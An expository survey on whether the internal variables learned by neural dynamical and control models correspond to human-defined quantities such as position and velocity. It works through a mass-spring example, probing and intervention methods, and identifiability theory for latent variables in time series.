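# Do the concepts learned by dynamical and control models match human-defined variables?

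## Learned states, concepts and human-defined variables

A dynamical model is a rule for computing how a system will change over time, and a controller is a rule for choosing actions that influence the system. For most of the history of engineering, people wrote both by hand, using variables they had chosen, such as position or temperature. Neural networks trained on recorded data now do much of this work, and they compute with internal variables that nobody chose or named. Some of these may match a human-defined variable, meaning a quantity or category, such as mass or overheating, that people use to describe the system and whose meaning they set beforehand. Others may not match anything people have a name for. This matters because an engineer who wants to correct a forecast has to know which internal number to change, and a scientist who hopes to learn physics from the model has to know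 what that number represents.

### A mass on a spring

The basic terms come from control engineering. *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization*, a course handout by Patel at IIT Kanpur, defines the state of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with the inputs from then on, determines its later behaviour. Inputs are the outside influences that someone can set, and outputs are what the sensors measure. A transition rule takes the current state and input and returns the next state.

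Patel's worked example is a mass on a spring with a damper, a part that resists motion as a shock absorber does. The position q of the mass is not enough to predict its future, since a mass at its rest point could be moving left, moving right or standing still. Position and velocity v together are enough, so they make up the state. The mass m, the stiffness k of the spring and the damping b are parameters: they stay constant while one spring moves but differ from spring to spring. With an outside force F as the input, Newton's second law gives

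m × acceleration = F − b·v − k·q

Sensors report at intervals, so Patel turns the law into a step-by-step rule by treating the rates of change as constant over a short time Δt (the forward Euler method). For m = 1, k = 1, b = 0.2 and Δt = 0.1 the transition rule becomes

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + 0.1·vₜ
vₜ₊₁ = −0.1·qₜ + 0.98·vₜ + 0.1·Fₜ

If someone pulls the mass to q = 1 and lets go, the position after one step is still 1 and the velocity is −0.1; after two steps the position is 0.99 and the velocity is −0.198. Position and velocity are the usual state variables, but others are possible. Waydo (2003), in *FAQ*, a note for a Caltech control course, points out that for two coupled masses, the sum and difference of the positions work as well as the positions themselves, although the number of state variables stays the same.

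Suppose now that the only sensor measures position. Velocity is still part of the state, but it no longer appears in the output, so a model has to reconstruct it from successive positions. A network that receives only positions and forecasts them well must therefore represent the information that velocity provides, but its training doesn't require it to represent that information as velocity in metres per second.

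Controllers raise the same issue. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) writes a feedback controller, or policy, as a function π that takes positions, velocities and time and returns the control inputs. For the spring, F = −2v is a simple policy that makes the oscillation die out faster. When the sensors miss part of the state, a policy generally needs the history of observations or a summary of it. In a trained network, that summary consists of internal variables without names.

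### Encode, propagate, decode

For a given input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. A latent is an internal variable of a learned model that nobody observes directly or labels; it may be a single activation or a combination of many. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describe a broad class of time-series models by what happens to the latents in three stages:

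- Encoding: uₜ = ENC(x₀, …, xₜ) turns the observations so far into latents.
- Propagation: zₜ₊₁ = PROP(earlier z, uₜ) carries the latents forward in time.
- Decoding: ŷ = DEC(zₜ₊₁) turns the result into a prediction.

In this notation, u stands for a latent, although control engineers often use it for the input, and x stands for an observation. For the spring, the encoder would take a series of measured positions, the propagation stage would serve as the transition rule, and the decoder would return the next position. The template covers recurrent networks, convolutional networks and state-space models. It also fits a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The embedding of each observation acts as the encoder, the stack of attention layers as the propagation stage, and the final task-specific layer as the decoder. Usually only the prediction ŷ has a human meaning, because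 training compares ŷ, but not u or z, with something that people measured or labelled.

De Felice and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a model can be hard to understand. Structural opacity concerns how the model computes, including what its recurrent states, attention weights or filters do. Semantic opacity concerns what its variables mean, and is present when nobody can restate the model's steps in the terms that specialists use. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model whose latents follow a short linear equation has little structural opacity, but its latents may be meaningless to everyone.

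*Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) gives the example of a bell-shaped cloud of particles that spreads by diffusion, with density proportional to exp(−x²/t). Existing methods may recover a latent Z that obeys dZ/dt ∝ −Z². This very simple equation fully describes how Z changes, but not what Z represents. Someone who knows about diffusion can work out that Z is the inverse of the cloud's variance, up to a constant factor. The paper's own method finds the meaning of each latent by learning, alongside the dynamics, a second function that ties the latent to an external quantity (in this case x²).

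### What semantic alignment requires

Semantic alignment means that a model's internal variables and mechanisms agree with the ones a person uses to understand the system. De Felice and colleagues give the example of an engineer monitoring a machine. A network predicts failure from a sequence of temperatures, while the engineer thinks in terms of overheating (temperature above a critical threshold), thermal stress (cumulative exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear that this stress causes). A human-defined variable like these becomes a concept when someone looks for it in a network or builds it into one.

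Overheating can serve as an instantaneous concept, a snapshot of the machine at one moment whose future nobody needs to model. Thermal stress is a dynamic concept: the engineer wants to forecast it, and it has to mean the same thing tomorrow as today. Writing C for the concept's value, De Felice and colleagues define alignment of an instantaneous concept as

P(Uₜ = Cₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1 at every time t,

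so that the encoder's latent equals the concept with certainty, given the observations. For a dynamic concept the equality must hold after propagation:

P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1 at every time t.

Static models, such as image classifiers, have no counterpart to this second condition. Both definitions cover only concepts that can be determined from the observations so far. Velocity qualifies once the network has received enough positions, but wear that does not affect the recorded temperatures does not qualify, even if it matters to the engineer.

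The right variables can still combine in ways that no one can follow. If a dense neural network links temperature, stress and degradation, the engineer can read off each value but cannot tell how one influenced another. De Felice and colleagues therefore add alignment of mechanisms. A mechanism is the conditional distribution of one variable given others, and it is aligned when it belongs to the set of distributions that the user accepts:

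P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M

The set M depends on the person. A physicist might accept only Newton's law for the spring, while a technician might accept any rule under which a stiffer spring pulls back harder. People often know only a looser constraint like the technician's, such as that one quantity never falls when another rises.

A mechanism can satisfy the formal set M while violating what the engineer meant by it. In their concrete version of the monitoring model, De Felice and colleagues compute the next value of thermal stress as g(stress) and suggest making g non-decreasing to reflect that heat damage is irreversible. But a non-decreasing function can return a value smaller than its input, as g(s) = s/2 does for positive s, and stress would then shrink over time. Irreversibility requires g(s) ≥ s.

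The definitions of concept alignment are also very strict. They require exact equality, which excludes a latent that tracks thermal stress closely but not perfectly, or tracks it in other units. De Felice and colleagues allow for different units or a coarser scale by replacing equality with τ(Zₜ) = Cₜ, where τ is a translation function, so a great deal depends on which translations are allowed. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability itself through translation. A function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating the result into the user's terms gives the same answer as translating the input and letting the user draw the conclusion. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is then interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user. They also treat interpretability as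 a matter of degree, since the two answers may agree on only some inputs. Checking every input is infeasible, as a hundred black-or-white pixels already allow 2¹⁰⁰ of them. As a safeguard, they require a sound translation to pick out the same objects before and after, so "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" ("red") but not "unum" ("one").

### Four questions about a match

In practice researchers fit the translation from data. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a concept from a network's activations. For a numerical concept such as velocity the usual score is R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains:

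R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A score of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. A high score is enough to answer one question about the match between network and concept, but three others need different evidence.

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of an undamped mass on a spring. They then asked which of three textbook numerical methods the networks had learned. The linear multistep method combines several past states, the Taylor expansion adds up successively finer corrections, and the matrix exponential computes the next state exactly. Each method relies on a characteristic quantity built from the spring's equation of motion and the time step. Using probes,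 they could decode the quantities for all three methods from the activations, with best R² scores of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84 respectively. On this evidence alone, the networks might have been using any or all of these methods.

A linear probe can recover a concept from a network even when no single internal variable corresponds to it. For example, if a network's two latents equal q + v and q − v, where q is position and v is velocity, a linear probe recovers both quantities perfectly, but changing either latent alone shifts both position and velocity. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) formalizes alignment between a machine's representation and a human observer's vocabulary, and relates it to disentanglement, the property that separate latents carry separate factors. A latent can also carry a distorted version of a concept. In a warm-up task where transformers had to infer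 a multiplier w from pairs of numbers, Kantamneni and colleagues found some that encoded w quadratically. When the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 in those networks, the outputs corresponded to a mixture of 0.5 and −0.5.

A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a powerful probe may work out a concept that the network itself never computes. Intervention is a better test. Kantamneni and colleagues rebuilt the activations of their spring networks from each method's quantity alone, put them back and let the networks predict. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing, compared with 11 of 25 for each of the other two methods,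 and the errors were about ten times smaller. The researchers also made artificial activations from only the matrix exponential, and probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real networks. The decent R² scores for those methods were therefore probably by-products of the matrix exponential.

That result holds for a spring without friction. When the researchers added damping, the best R² for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the share of activation variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. They caution against generalising. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, since the network may store the same information elsewhere too.

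A concept that the model uses may still explain only a small part of its behavior. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when only the concepts' values are available. In the paper's example, the output depends on whether an odd number of switches is on. The score is 1 when the concepts include every switch, but drops to 0 if one is missing.

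A latent variable that matches a concept at encoding may not keep matching it over time. For example, an encoder may extract velocity exactly, but the propagation stage may then mix a little position into the same latent at each step. De Felice and colleagues warn that alignment could decay exponentially unless something preserves it during propagation, and they propose a training loss that checks concepts both before and after propagation. If a yes-or-no concept is preserved at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it is preserved through a hundred steps with probability 0.37. To detect such drift, a researcher has to fit the probe once and apply it unchanged at later steps, because a probe refitted at every step would adapt to the drift and hide it.

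Researchers disagree about whether alignment has to be built into a model or can be found after training. De Felice and colleagues want it built in. They regard a correspondence discovered later as incidental, because ordinary training does nothing to enforce it. They also object that an explanation fitted afterwards is a different model from the one that makes the predictions, so its patterns may not be the ones the network uses. One argument for looking afterwards is that, as Yeh and colleagues point out, such methods apply in principle to any trained network, whereas a model designed around concepts explains only itself. Someone also has to choose the concepts for such a model and usually label them over time, and the model may lose accuracy if the list is incomplete. De Felice and colleagues reply that language models can help with the labelling and that extra pathways around the concepts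 can restore the accuracy, though they admit that information may then bypass the concepts. The spring experiments somewhat support looking afterwards, since interventions gave good evidence that the transformers use the matrix exponential even though nobody designed them around it. But this required a system simple enough for the researchers to list the candidate methods in advance, and engineers diagnosing a failing machine seldom have such a list.

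## Theory: why many sets of internal variables fit the same behaviour

A network can just as well store q + v and q − v as position q and velocity v. For almost any dynamical model, infinitely many other sets of internal variables produce exactly the same outputs, so forecasting accuracy cannot be used to choose between them. Identifiability theory studies when data and stated assumptions determine a variable or parameter, either exactly or up to a known class of changes, such as a change of units. Much of it predates deep learning, but it also applies to neural networks.

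### Changing coordinates in a linear model

In matrix form, the transition rule and output of the spring are

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B Fₜ
yₜ = C xₜ

where x = (q, v) is the state, F the outside force and y the measured position. With the values used earlier, A = [[1, 0.1], [−0.1, 0.98]] (each inner bracket is a row), B = (0, 0.1) and C = (1, 0). Now let a second model store z = Tx instead of x, where T is any invertible matrix. Since x = T⁻¹z, substitution gives

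zₜ₊₁ = TAT⁻¹ zₜ + TB Fₜ
yₜ = CT⁻¹ zₜ

The second model therefore uses A′ = TAT⁻¹, B′ = TB and C′ = CT⁻¹. To compare the two, suppose someone gives the resting mass a single push of size 1. In the first model the output j + 1 steps later is CAʲB. In the second it is

C′(A′)ʲB′ = CT⁻¹ · TAʲT⁻¹ · TB = CAʲB

because each T⁻¹T cancels. The response to any series of pushes is a sum of such single responses, so the two models agree on all of them. They also agree on free motion if the second model starts from z₀ = Tx₀. *Efficient learning of hidden state LTI state space models of unknown order* (2022) concludes that a learner can recover only one representative of a whole class of equivalent models.

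Take T = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so that z = (q + v, q − v). Then T⁻¹ is half of T, and

A′ = [[0.99, −0.09], [0.11, 0.99]], B′ = (0.1, −0.1), C′ = (0.5, 0.5)

If someone pulls the mass to q = 1 and lets go, these latents start at (1, 1) and move to (0.90, 1.10) and then (0.792, 1.188). Half their sum gives positions of 1, 1 and 0.99, exactly as in the original model. A linear probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) therefore recovers position perfectly, even though neither latent is position by itself.

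According to Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, such a change preserves the eigenvalues of A but not its pattern of zeros, which people often read as a diagram of which variable influences which. The eigenvalues set the rates of decay and oscillation. For the spring, they are about 0.99 ± 0.0995i in both versions, so the oscillation shrinks by about 0.5% per step and repeats about every 63 steps.

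Two connected tanks of warm water show how such a diagram can mislead. Suppose that at each step, each tank keeps 0.7 of its own excess temperature and gains 0.2 of the other's, so that A = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]]. If the variables are instead the sum and difference of the two temperatures, the matrix becomes [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]], and neither variable influences the other. Researchers often add a training penalty that favours zeros in the matrix, hoping to find the true structure, but here it would favour the sum and difference over the individual tank temperatures. Elvira points out that all the equivalent models fit the data equally well, so the penalty only chooses among them, and reports no known general proof that the sparse choice is unique, even allowing for reordering and rescaling.

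Engineers call these linear changes of coordinates similarity transformations. *Quantum Hamiltonian Identifiability via a Similarity Transformation Approach and Beyond* (2018) relies on Kalman's theorem that a similarity transformation connects any two linear models with the same number of state variables and the same input-output behaviour. The theorem holds if inputs can reach every state and every state can be inferred from the outputs, and the spring meets both conditions. So if a linear network with two latents reproduces the spring's responses exactly, a linear probe must recover position and velocity with an R² of 1. This perfect score is no evidence about which coordinates the network uses.

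Knowing what the sensors measure reduces the ambiguity. Elvira shows that if the output matrix is known and the sensors provide enough independent readings to determine the whole state at a single instant, the only transformation left is T = I, which changes nothing. The spring's single position sensor does not provide enough readings. Keeping C = (1, 0) forces the first latent to equal q, but the second can be aq + bv for any a and any nonzero b.

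### Nonlinear coordinates and Hamiltonian systems

The same substitution works when the rule is nonlinear. If xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, Fₜ) and yₜ = h(xₜ), then for any invertible function φ the latents z = φ(x) obey

zₜ₊₁ = φ(f(φ⁻¹(zₜ), Fₜ))
yₜ = h(φ⁻¹(zₜ))

and give the same outputs. For example, a network could store q and v + q³. It would still contain the velocity in full, since v = z₂ − z₁³, but a linear probe would generally recover it imperfectly. In the nonlinear case, then, a linear probe can fail on a variable that the network does carry. A more flexible probe would find it.

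Some methods describe a nonlinear system with a longer list of variables, such as q, v, q² and qv, chosen so that a linear rule fits them approximately. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) notes that this makes the problem worse, because each list gives its own coordinates and matrices for the same behaviour. It calls simplified forms of those matrices "model choices rather than truths". Sparse autoencoders can raise a similar problem, because they can learn different dictionaries for the same activations.

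One might hope that physical laws built into a network would settle the matter. A common way to build them in uses Hamilton's equations, which derive all motion from a single function H, usually the energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here p is the momentum, which is mass times velocity for the spring. Without friction, the spring has H = p²/(2m) + kq²/2. Not every pair of variables satisfies equations of this form. For example, if we replace q with q + q³ and keep p, no H works.

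Many other pairs do satisfy them. A change of variables that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations is a canonical transformation, and a simple example is Q = p, P = −q. Writing K for the energy in the new variables, K = Q²/(2m) + kP²/2, and

dQ/dt = dp/dt = −kq = kP = ∂K/∂P
dP/dt = −dq/dt = −p/m = −Q/m = −∂K/∂Q

So the old momentum now serves as the position. The new energy function is that of another spring, with mass 1/k and stiffness 1/m. When m = k = 1, the two energy functions are identical, so a researcher cannot tell from the equations which variable is the position.

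In that case, the swapped variables Q and P are the position and momentum that the mass will have a quarter of an oscillation later. More generally, *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) treats the step from a state to a later state as a canonical transformation. A network could therefore represent the spring's future state instead of its present one and still satisfy Hamilton's equations exactly.

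*SyMetric* (2021), a paper on learning dynamics from images, gives another set of variables for the spring, called action-angle coordinates. For m = k = 1, the action is (q² + p²)/2, which stays constant, and the angle is the phase of the oscillation, which advances at a constant rate. A physicist would recognise these variables, and they are useful for many purposes, but a probe for position would have to combine the square root of the action with the sine of the angle.

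This matters for methods that learn the coordinates along with the dynamics. *Unifying physical systems' inductive biases in neural ODE using dynamics constraints* (2022) trains an invertible network to turn the observed variables into canonical ones, because finding these by hand can take expertise and trial and error. Hamilton's equations alone do not make such a network learn position and momentum rather than another canonical pair.

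### Parameters that the output cannot separate

Parameters raise a separate problem, which remains even when everyone agrees on the state variables. Without friction or outside force, the spring obeys

acceleration = −(k/m)·q

so its free motion depends only on the ratio k/m. A spring with k = 4 and m = 2 moves exactly like one with k = 2 and m = 1 if both start from the same position and velocity. A known force separates them. If someone applies a force of 2 to each mass while it rests at q = 0, the heavier one accelerates at 1 and the lighter one at 2.

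*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) treats the model as a map from parameters θ and initial state x₀ to the whole output curve. A parameter is globally structurally identifiable if, for almost every θ and x₀, any other choice that gives the same curve has the same value of that parameter. It is locally identifiable if this holds among nearby choices. For example, if the spring's equation is written as acceleration = −ω²q, then ω is identifiable locally but not globally, since −ω gives the same motion. If a parameter is not even locally identifiable, a continuum of values fits equally well. These definitions assume continuous, noise-free measurements.

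The answer depends on the sensors as well as the equations. Suppose the position sensor has an unknown scale c, so that it reports y = cq. The readings then obey

acceleration of y = −(k/m)·y + (c/m)·F

and a known force reveals c/m instead of the mass. The values m = 1, k = 2, c = 1 produce the same readings as m = 2, k = 4, c = 2, although the true displacement caused by the force is half as large in the second case. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, describe this link between the two kinds of ambiguity: as parameters move along a set that leaves the output unchanged, the hidden variables can change too, for instance by a scaling factor.

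Scarce or noisy data cause a different kind of uncertainty, called practical non-identifiability. A noisy recording of a small fraction of one oscillation may leave k/m almost unconstrained. A longer recording will narrow down k/m, but no amount of free motion will determine k itself. Wieland and colleagues recommend using the profile likelihood to distinguish the two situations. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and plots the lowest error achievable. For k in free motion the plot is flat, because adjusting m can always compensate. For a practically non-identifiable parameter the error varies, but in at least one direction it never rises enough to exclude extreme values. Wieland and colleagues show that a popular shortcut, which estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the error at the best fit, can miss practical non-identifiability.

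More of the same data resolves only practical non-identifiability. To resolve structural non-identifiability, a researcher can add a known input or a new kind of measurement, fix one parameter from outside knowledge, or rewrite the model in terms of combinations that the data do determine, such as k/m. Alsammani stresses that attaching a neural network to the equations does not remove the problem. Physics-informed networks, whose training penalises violations of known equations, are powerful but do not guarantee identifiable dynamics either, as Boussard, Debouchage and Saulus (2026) note in *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems*.

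### Two impossibility results

Coordinate changes and parameter ambiguities arise in models of systems over time. Two well-known theorems concern the simpler problem of recovering the hidden factors that produced a set of separate observations. The observations have no labels, and the only assumption about the factors is that they are statistically independent.

When the observations are linear mixtures of independent factors, independent component analysis can recover the factors up to order, sign and scale, as long as they do not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). Independent Gaussian factors with equal variances have the same distribution after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data.

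For nonlinear mixtures, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. The proof uses a construction that goes back to Darmois in the early 1950s. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, keep x₁ and replace x₂ by

z = P(x₂ < observed value | x₁)

which is the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. A child's growth chart does the same thing. Height depends on age, but a child's height percentile for their age does not, and age and percentile together still determine height. The data on age and height therefore split into two independent factors. But one could equally start from height and compute each child's age percentile among children of that height, which gives another pair of independent factors. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*,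 extend the construction to any number of variables and point out that mixing the observations first, in any linear way, generally leads to yet another solution.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues reached a related result for disentanglement. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), they start from two or more independent factors z with a probability density. They prove that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The construction has four steps:

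1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussians keep their joint distribution under this step.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

Suppose a factory's springs vary independently in stiffness and damping. The matrix T from the spring example, divided by √2, is suitable for step 3. A spring at the 84th percentile for stiffness and the 50th for damping has Gaussian values of about (1, 0), which become (0.71, 0.71), or the 76th percentile on both new factors. A spring at the 50th percentile on both old factors stays at the 50th on both new ones, so changing only the stiffness changes both new factors. A decoder that first applies the inverse of f produces the same observations from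 the new factors as the original decoder did from stiffness and damping. The learner's only data are these observations, which don't determine which pair is the real one. Latents that separate one pair must mix the other.

To test how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. None of the label-free scores they tried, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs. When they chose settings on one data set and applied them to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59% of the time. The data sets were small, artificial image collections without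 dynamics, so the percentages may not apply to forecasting models. But good forecasting runs are probably also hard to recognise without labels, because many models with different latents can fit equally well.

Neither theorem rules out recovery for every real system. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the 2018 theorem leaves out the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the right factors. Restricting the mixing function or labelling some examples can also make recovery possible. The 2018 theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. This matters for mechanical systems, whose state variables are seldom independent. At a given energy, for example, a frictionless spring's position determines its speed.

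The Darmois construction also assumes that the observations are independent of one another, which successive readings from a machine are not. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain that if the factors are separate time series, each must be independent of the others at every time lag, and this adds many constraints that the construction does not satisfy. Data over time are still not enough, because the changes of coordinates for the spring left entire output trajectories unchanged. A learner also needs assumptions about the hidden variables, the noise or the sensors.

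### Harmless for forecasting, harmful for other uses

A forecaster who needs only the measured output, under the same conditions as in training, can ignore all of these ambiguities because the equivalent models predict the same output. Predictions of anything unmeasured are less reliable. Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability*, warn that estimates of structurally unidentifiable parameters are meaningless and that predictions of unmeasured state variables can be wrong.

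Naming the latents is harder, but how much harder depends on the ambiguity. A few labelled examples can fix an unknown order, sign or unit. For the spring, two noise-free measurements of position and velocity determine even an unknown matrix T, provided one state is not a multiple of the other. An arbitrary nonlinear φ may need labels across the whole operating range. Separating the latents does not remove the need for labels. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* argues that disentanglement alone does not make concepts interpretable. For example, a child's age and height percentile are independent, but they are of little direct use to someone who wants to know whether the child can reach a shelf.

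Changing a latent can have side effects even when it exactly matches a human-defined variable. Suppose a network stores q and q + v, where q is a mass's position and v is its velocity. A probe would recover the position perfectly from the first latent. Yet if a researcher raises that latent by 1 and leaves the other alone, the velocity falls by 1, because q + v has to stay the same. To move the mass without changing its velocity, the researcher must raise both latents by 1. The effect of changing one latent therefore depends on which other variables are held constant, so steering along a probe's weights can change more than the variable the probe was trained to predict.

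Parameters that fit the same behaviour can give different predictions under new conditions. The springs with k = 4, m = 2 and k = 2, m = 1 both complete an oscillation in about 4.4 seconds (in standard units). With an extra mass of 1 attached to each, the first takes about 5.4 seconds and the second about 6.3. Training a network only on free motion does not determine which of these predictions it should make. The same ambiguity affects a controller that must produce a given acceleration, because the heavier mass needs twice the force. The latents learned by a quadrotor's controller can likewise be consistent with many physical models, so good flight under familiar conditions does not establish which physical quantity each latent represents.

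## Theory: conditions under which data over time single out the variables

To choose among models that produce the same outputs, a learner needs an assumption that some of those models violate. Since 2016, researchers have proved theorems about which assumptions are enough for time series. In many of them, hidden variables s evolve over time, and an unknown, invertible function f maps them to the observations, x = f(s). Each theorem gives a condition under which s is identifiable and how much ambiguity remains.

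### Changing statistics

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved the first general result of this kind for nonlinear mixtures. Their method divides a recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment a single observation came from. The latents come from the network's last hidden layer, h(x). The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another and that their distributions differ between segments.

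The proof is easiest to follow when each hidden variable has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let λᵢ(τ) be one divided by the variance of variable i in segment τ.

1. The log-density of an observation in segment τ is
   log p_τ(x) = −½ Σᵢ λᵢ(τ)·sᵢ² + J(x) + c(τ),
   where J(x) accounts for how f stretches space and c(τ) is constant within the segment.
2. Subtract the same expression for segment 1. Since f is the same in every segment, J(x) cancels:
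   log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = −½ Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)]·sᵢ² + constant.
3. With unlimited data, segments of equal length and a flexible enough network, the best classifier's score for segment τ, w_τ·h(x) + b_τ, equals this difference.
4. Each segment therefore gives a linear equation connecting the squares sᵢ² to the latents. If the λᵢ change in sufficiently different ways (the matrix of differences has full column rank), the equations determine each square as a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant.
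5. The learner does not know the weights, but the squares are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear independent component analysis can separate them. Because f is invertible, the observations also show on which side of zero each sᵢ lies.

The order of the variables remains unknown, and each variable may be transformed by an unknown strictly monotonic function, like a temperature given on an unfamiliar scale with uneven degrees.

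The condition in step 4 can easily fail. Suppose random forces shake the spring from the earlier sections, and two sensors return scrambled readings of its position q and velocity v. After a while, q and v are Gaussian and independent at any given instant, which is all the proof requires of their distribution. But if only the strength of the shaking changes between segments, both variances grow or shrink by the same factor. Every equation then contains the same combination, kq² + mv², which is twice the energy, so the classifier's latents are only guaranteed to reveal the energy. If the stiffness k also changes between segments, it alters only the variance of the position, and the two variables can be separated.

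In simulations with 20 hidden variables, Hyvärinen and Morioka's method recovered the variables' magnitudes reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the other methods they tested failed. Recovery became harder as they added layers to the mixing function. They also applied the method to brain recordings from nine volunteers, where its latents helped classify sights, sounds and touches better than the alternatives. This result shows that the latents are useful, but it cannot confirm that they match the true hidden variables, which are unknown for brain recordings.

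### Dependence on the past

Hidden variables with constant statistics can still be identified from how each depends on its own past. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) describes permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish stretches of data in their original order from randomly shuffled ones. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) lists the method's assumptions: the hidden series are independent of each other, each has constant statistics and depends on its own past, and this dependence is not "quasi-Gaussian" (roughly, rescaling the values does not reduce it to that of a Gaussian series). The method then recovers the variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each.

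SlowVAE, from *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), assumes that hidden variables usually change very little from one step to the next but occasionally jump. In the simplest case, the density of the changes d₁ and d₂ in two variables is proportional to exp(−|d₁| − |d₂|), so its contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. Rotating the variables moves the corners off the axes, so the rotation can be detected from the data. It could not be detected if the changes were independent Gaussians with equal variance, because their contours are circles. The variables are identifiable up to order and sign, provided the shape of the distribution is known.

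These assumptions suit separate objects in a video better than the state of a machine. The position and velocity of a single mass cannot evolve independently, because the velocity determines how the position changes.

### Known mechanisms

Ahuja and colleagues drop the requirement of independence and ask what a learner gains from knowing the transition rule m. Successive observations then satisfy

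xₜ₊₁ = f(m(f⁻¹(xₜ)))

Suppose a second function f̃ fits the same observations with the same rule. Let a(s) = f̃⁻¹(f(s)) be the function that translates the true variables into the learned ones. Setting the two descriptions equal and cancelling gives

a(m(s)) = m(a(s)) for every state s

In other words, translating before or after the system takes a step gives the same result. Ahuja and colleagues show that the converse also holds, so the remaining ambiguity is exactly the set of invertible functions that commute with m. An ordinary autoencoder, which only reproduces its current input, corresponds to m(s) = s. Every function commutes with this rule, so the rule imposes no constraint.

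Even an exact law of motion m leaves some ambiguity. Because m commutes with itself, a network may store a later state instead of the current one, as with Hamilton's equations.

Using several known rules reduces the ambiguity, since a must commute with all of them. For the spring, applying known forces of varying size removes it entirely. Two successive pushes can displace the spring's state by any amount, and a must preserve every such displacement. So a can only add a constant, which must be zero for this spring. Position and velocity are then the only possible latents, even if the sensors scramble them nonlinearly.

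If the learner has to find the rule as well as the variables, a different rule with different latents can fit the same data. For example, adding numbers becomes multiplying latents if the latents store the numbers' exponentials. Ahuja and colleagues point out that such alternatives are easy to construct when the candidate rules include any flexible neural network, as they usually do in forecasting. If the rule is known only to be linear apart from a changing offset, the learner can, under suitable conditions, recover the state up to a linear transformation and a constant.

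### Actions and interventions

An experimenter can also separate a system's variables by intervening on them. The method in *CITRIS* (2022) receives each observation together with a list of the variables that someone has just intervened on. It assumes that the system's rules stay the same over time and that each variable depends only on the previous time step.

According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), this identifies the "minimal causal variables", the parts of each variable that respond to interventions. If someone can set a wheel's angle but never its speed, only the angle is recovered. Each recovered part may occupy several latents, which can be mixed with one another. The experimenter must also sometimes intervene on one variable of each pair without the other, because two variables that always change together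 cannot be told apart.

The assumption about time steps matters for slow sensors. If a heater raises both temperature and pressure between two readings, the effect appears instantaneous. A successor, iCITRIS, handles such effects, but *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that it requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. BISCUIT, a related method, does not need the list of intervened variables. It uses an observed action, such as a robot's movement, and assumes that the action either interacts with a given variable or does not. Each variable needs its own yes-or-no pattern of interactions across actions. Because n actions allow 2ⁿ patterns, a modest number of actions can separate many variables, up to order and an invertible transformation of each.

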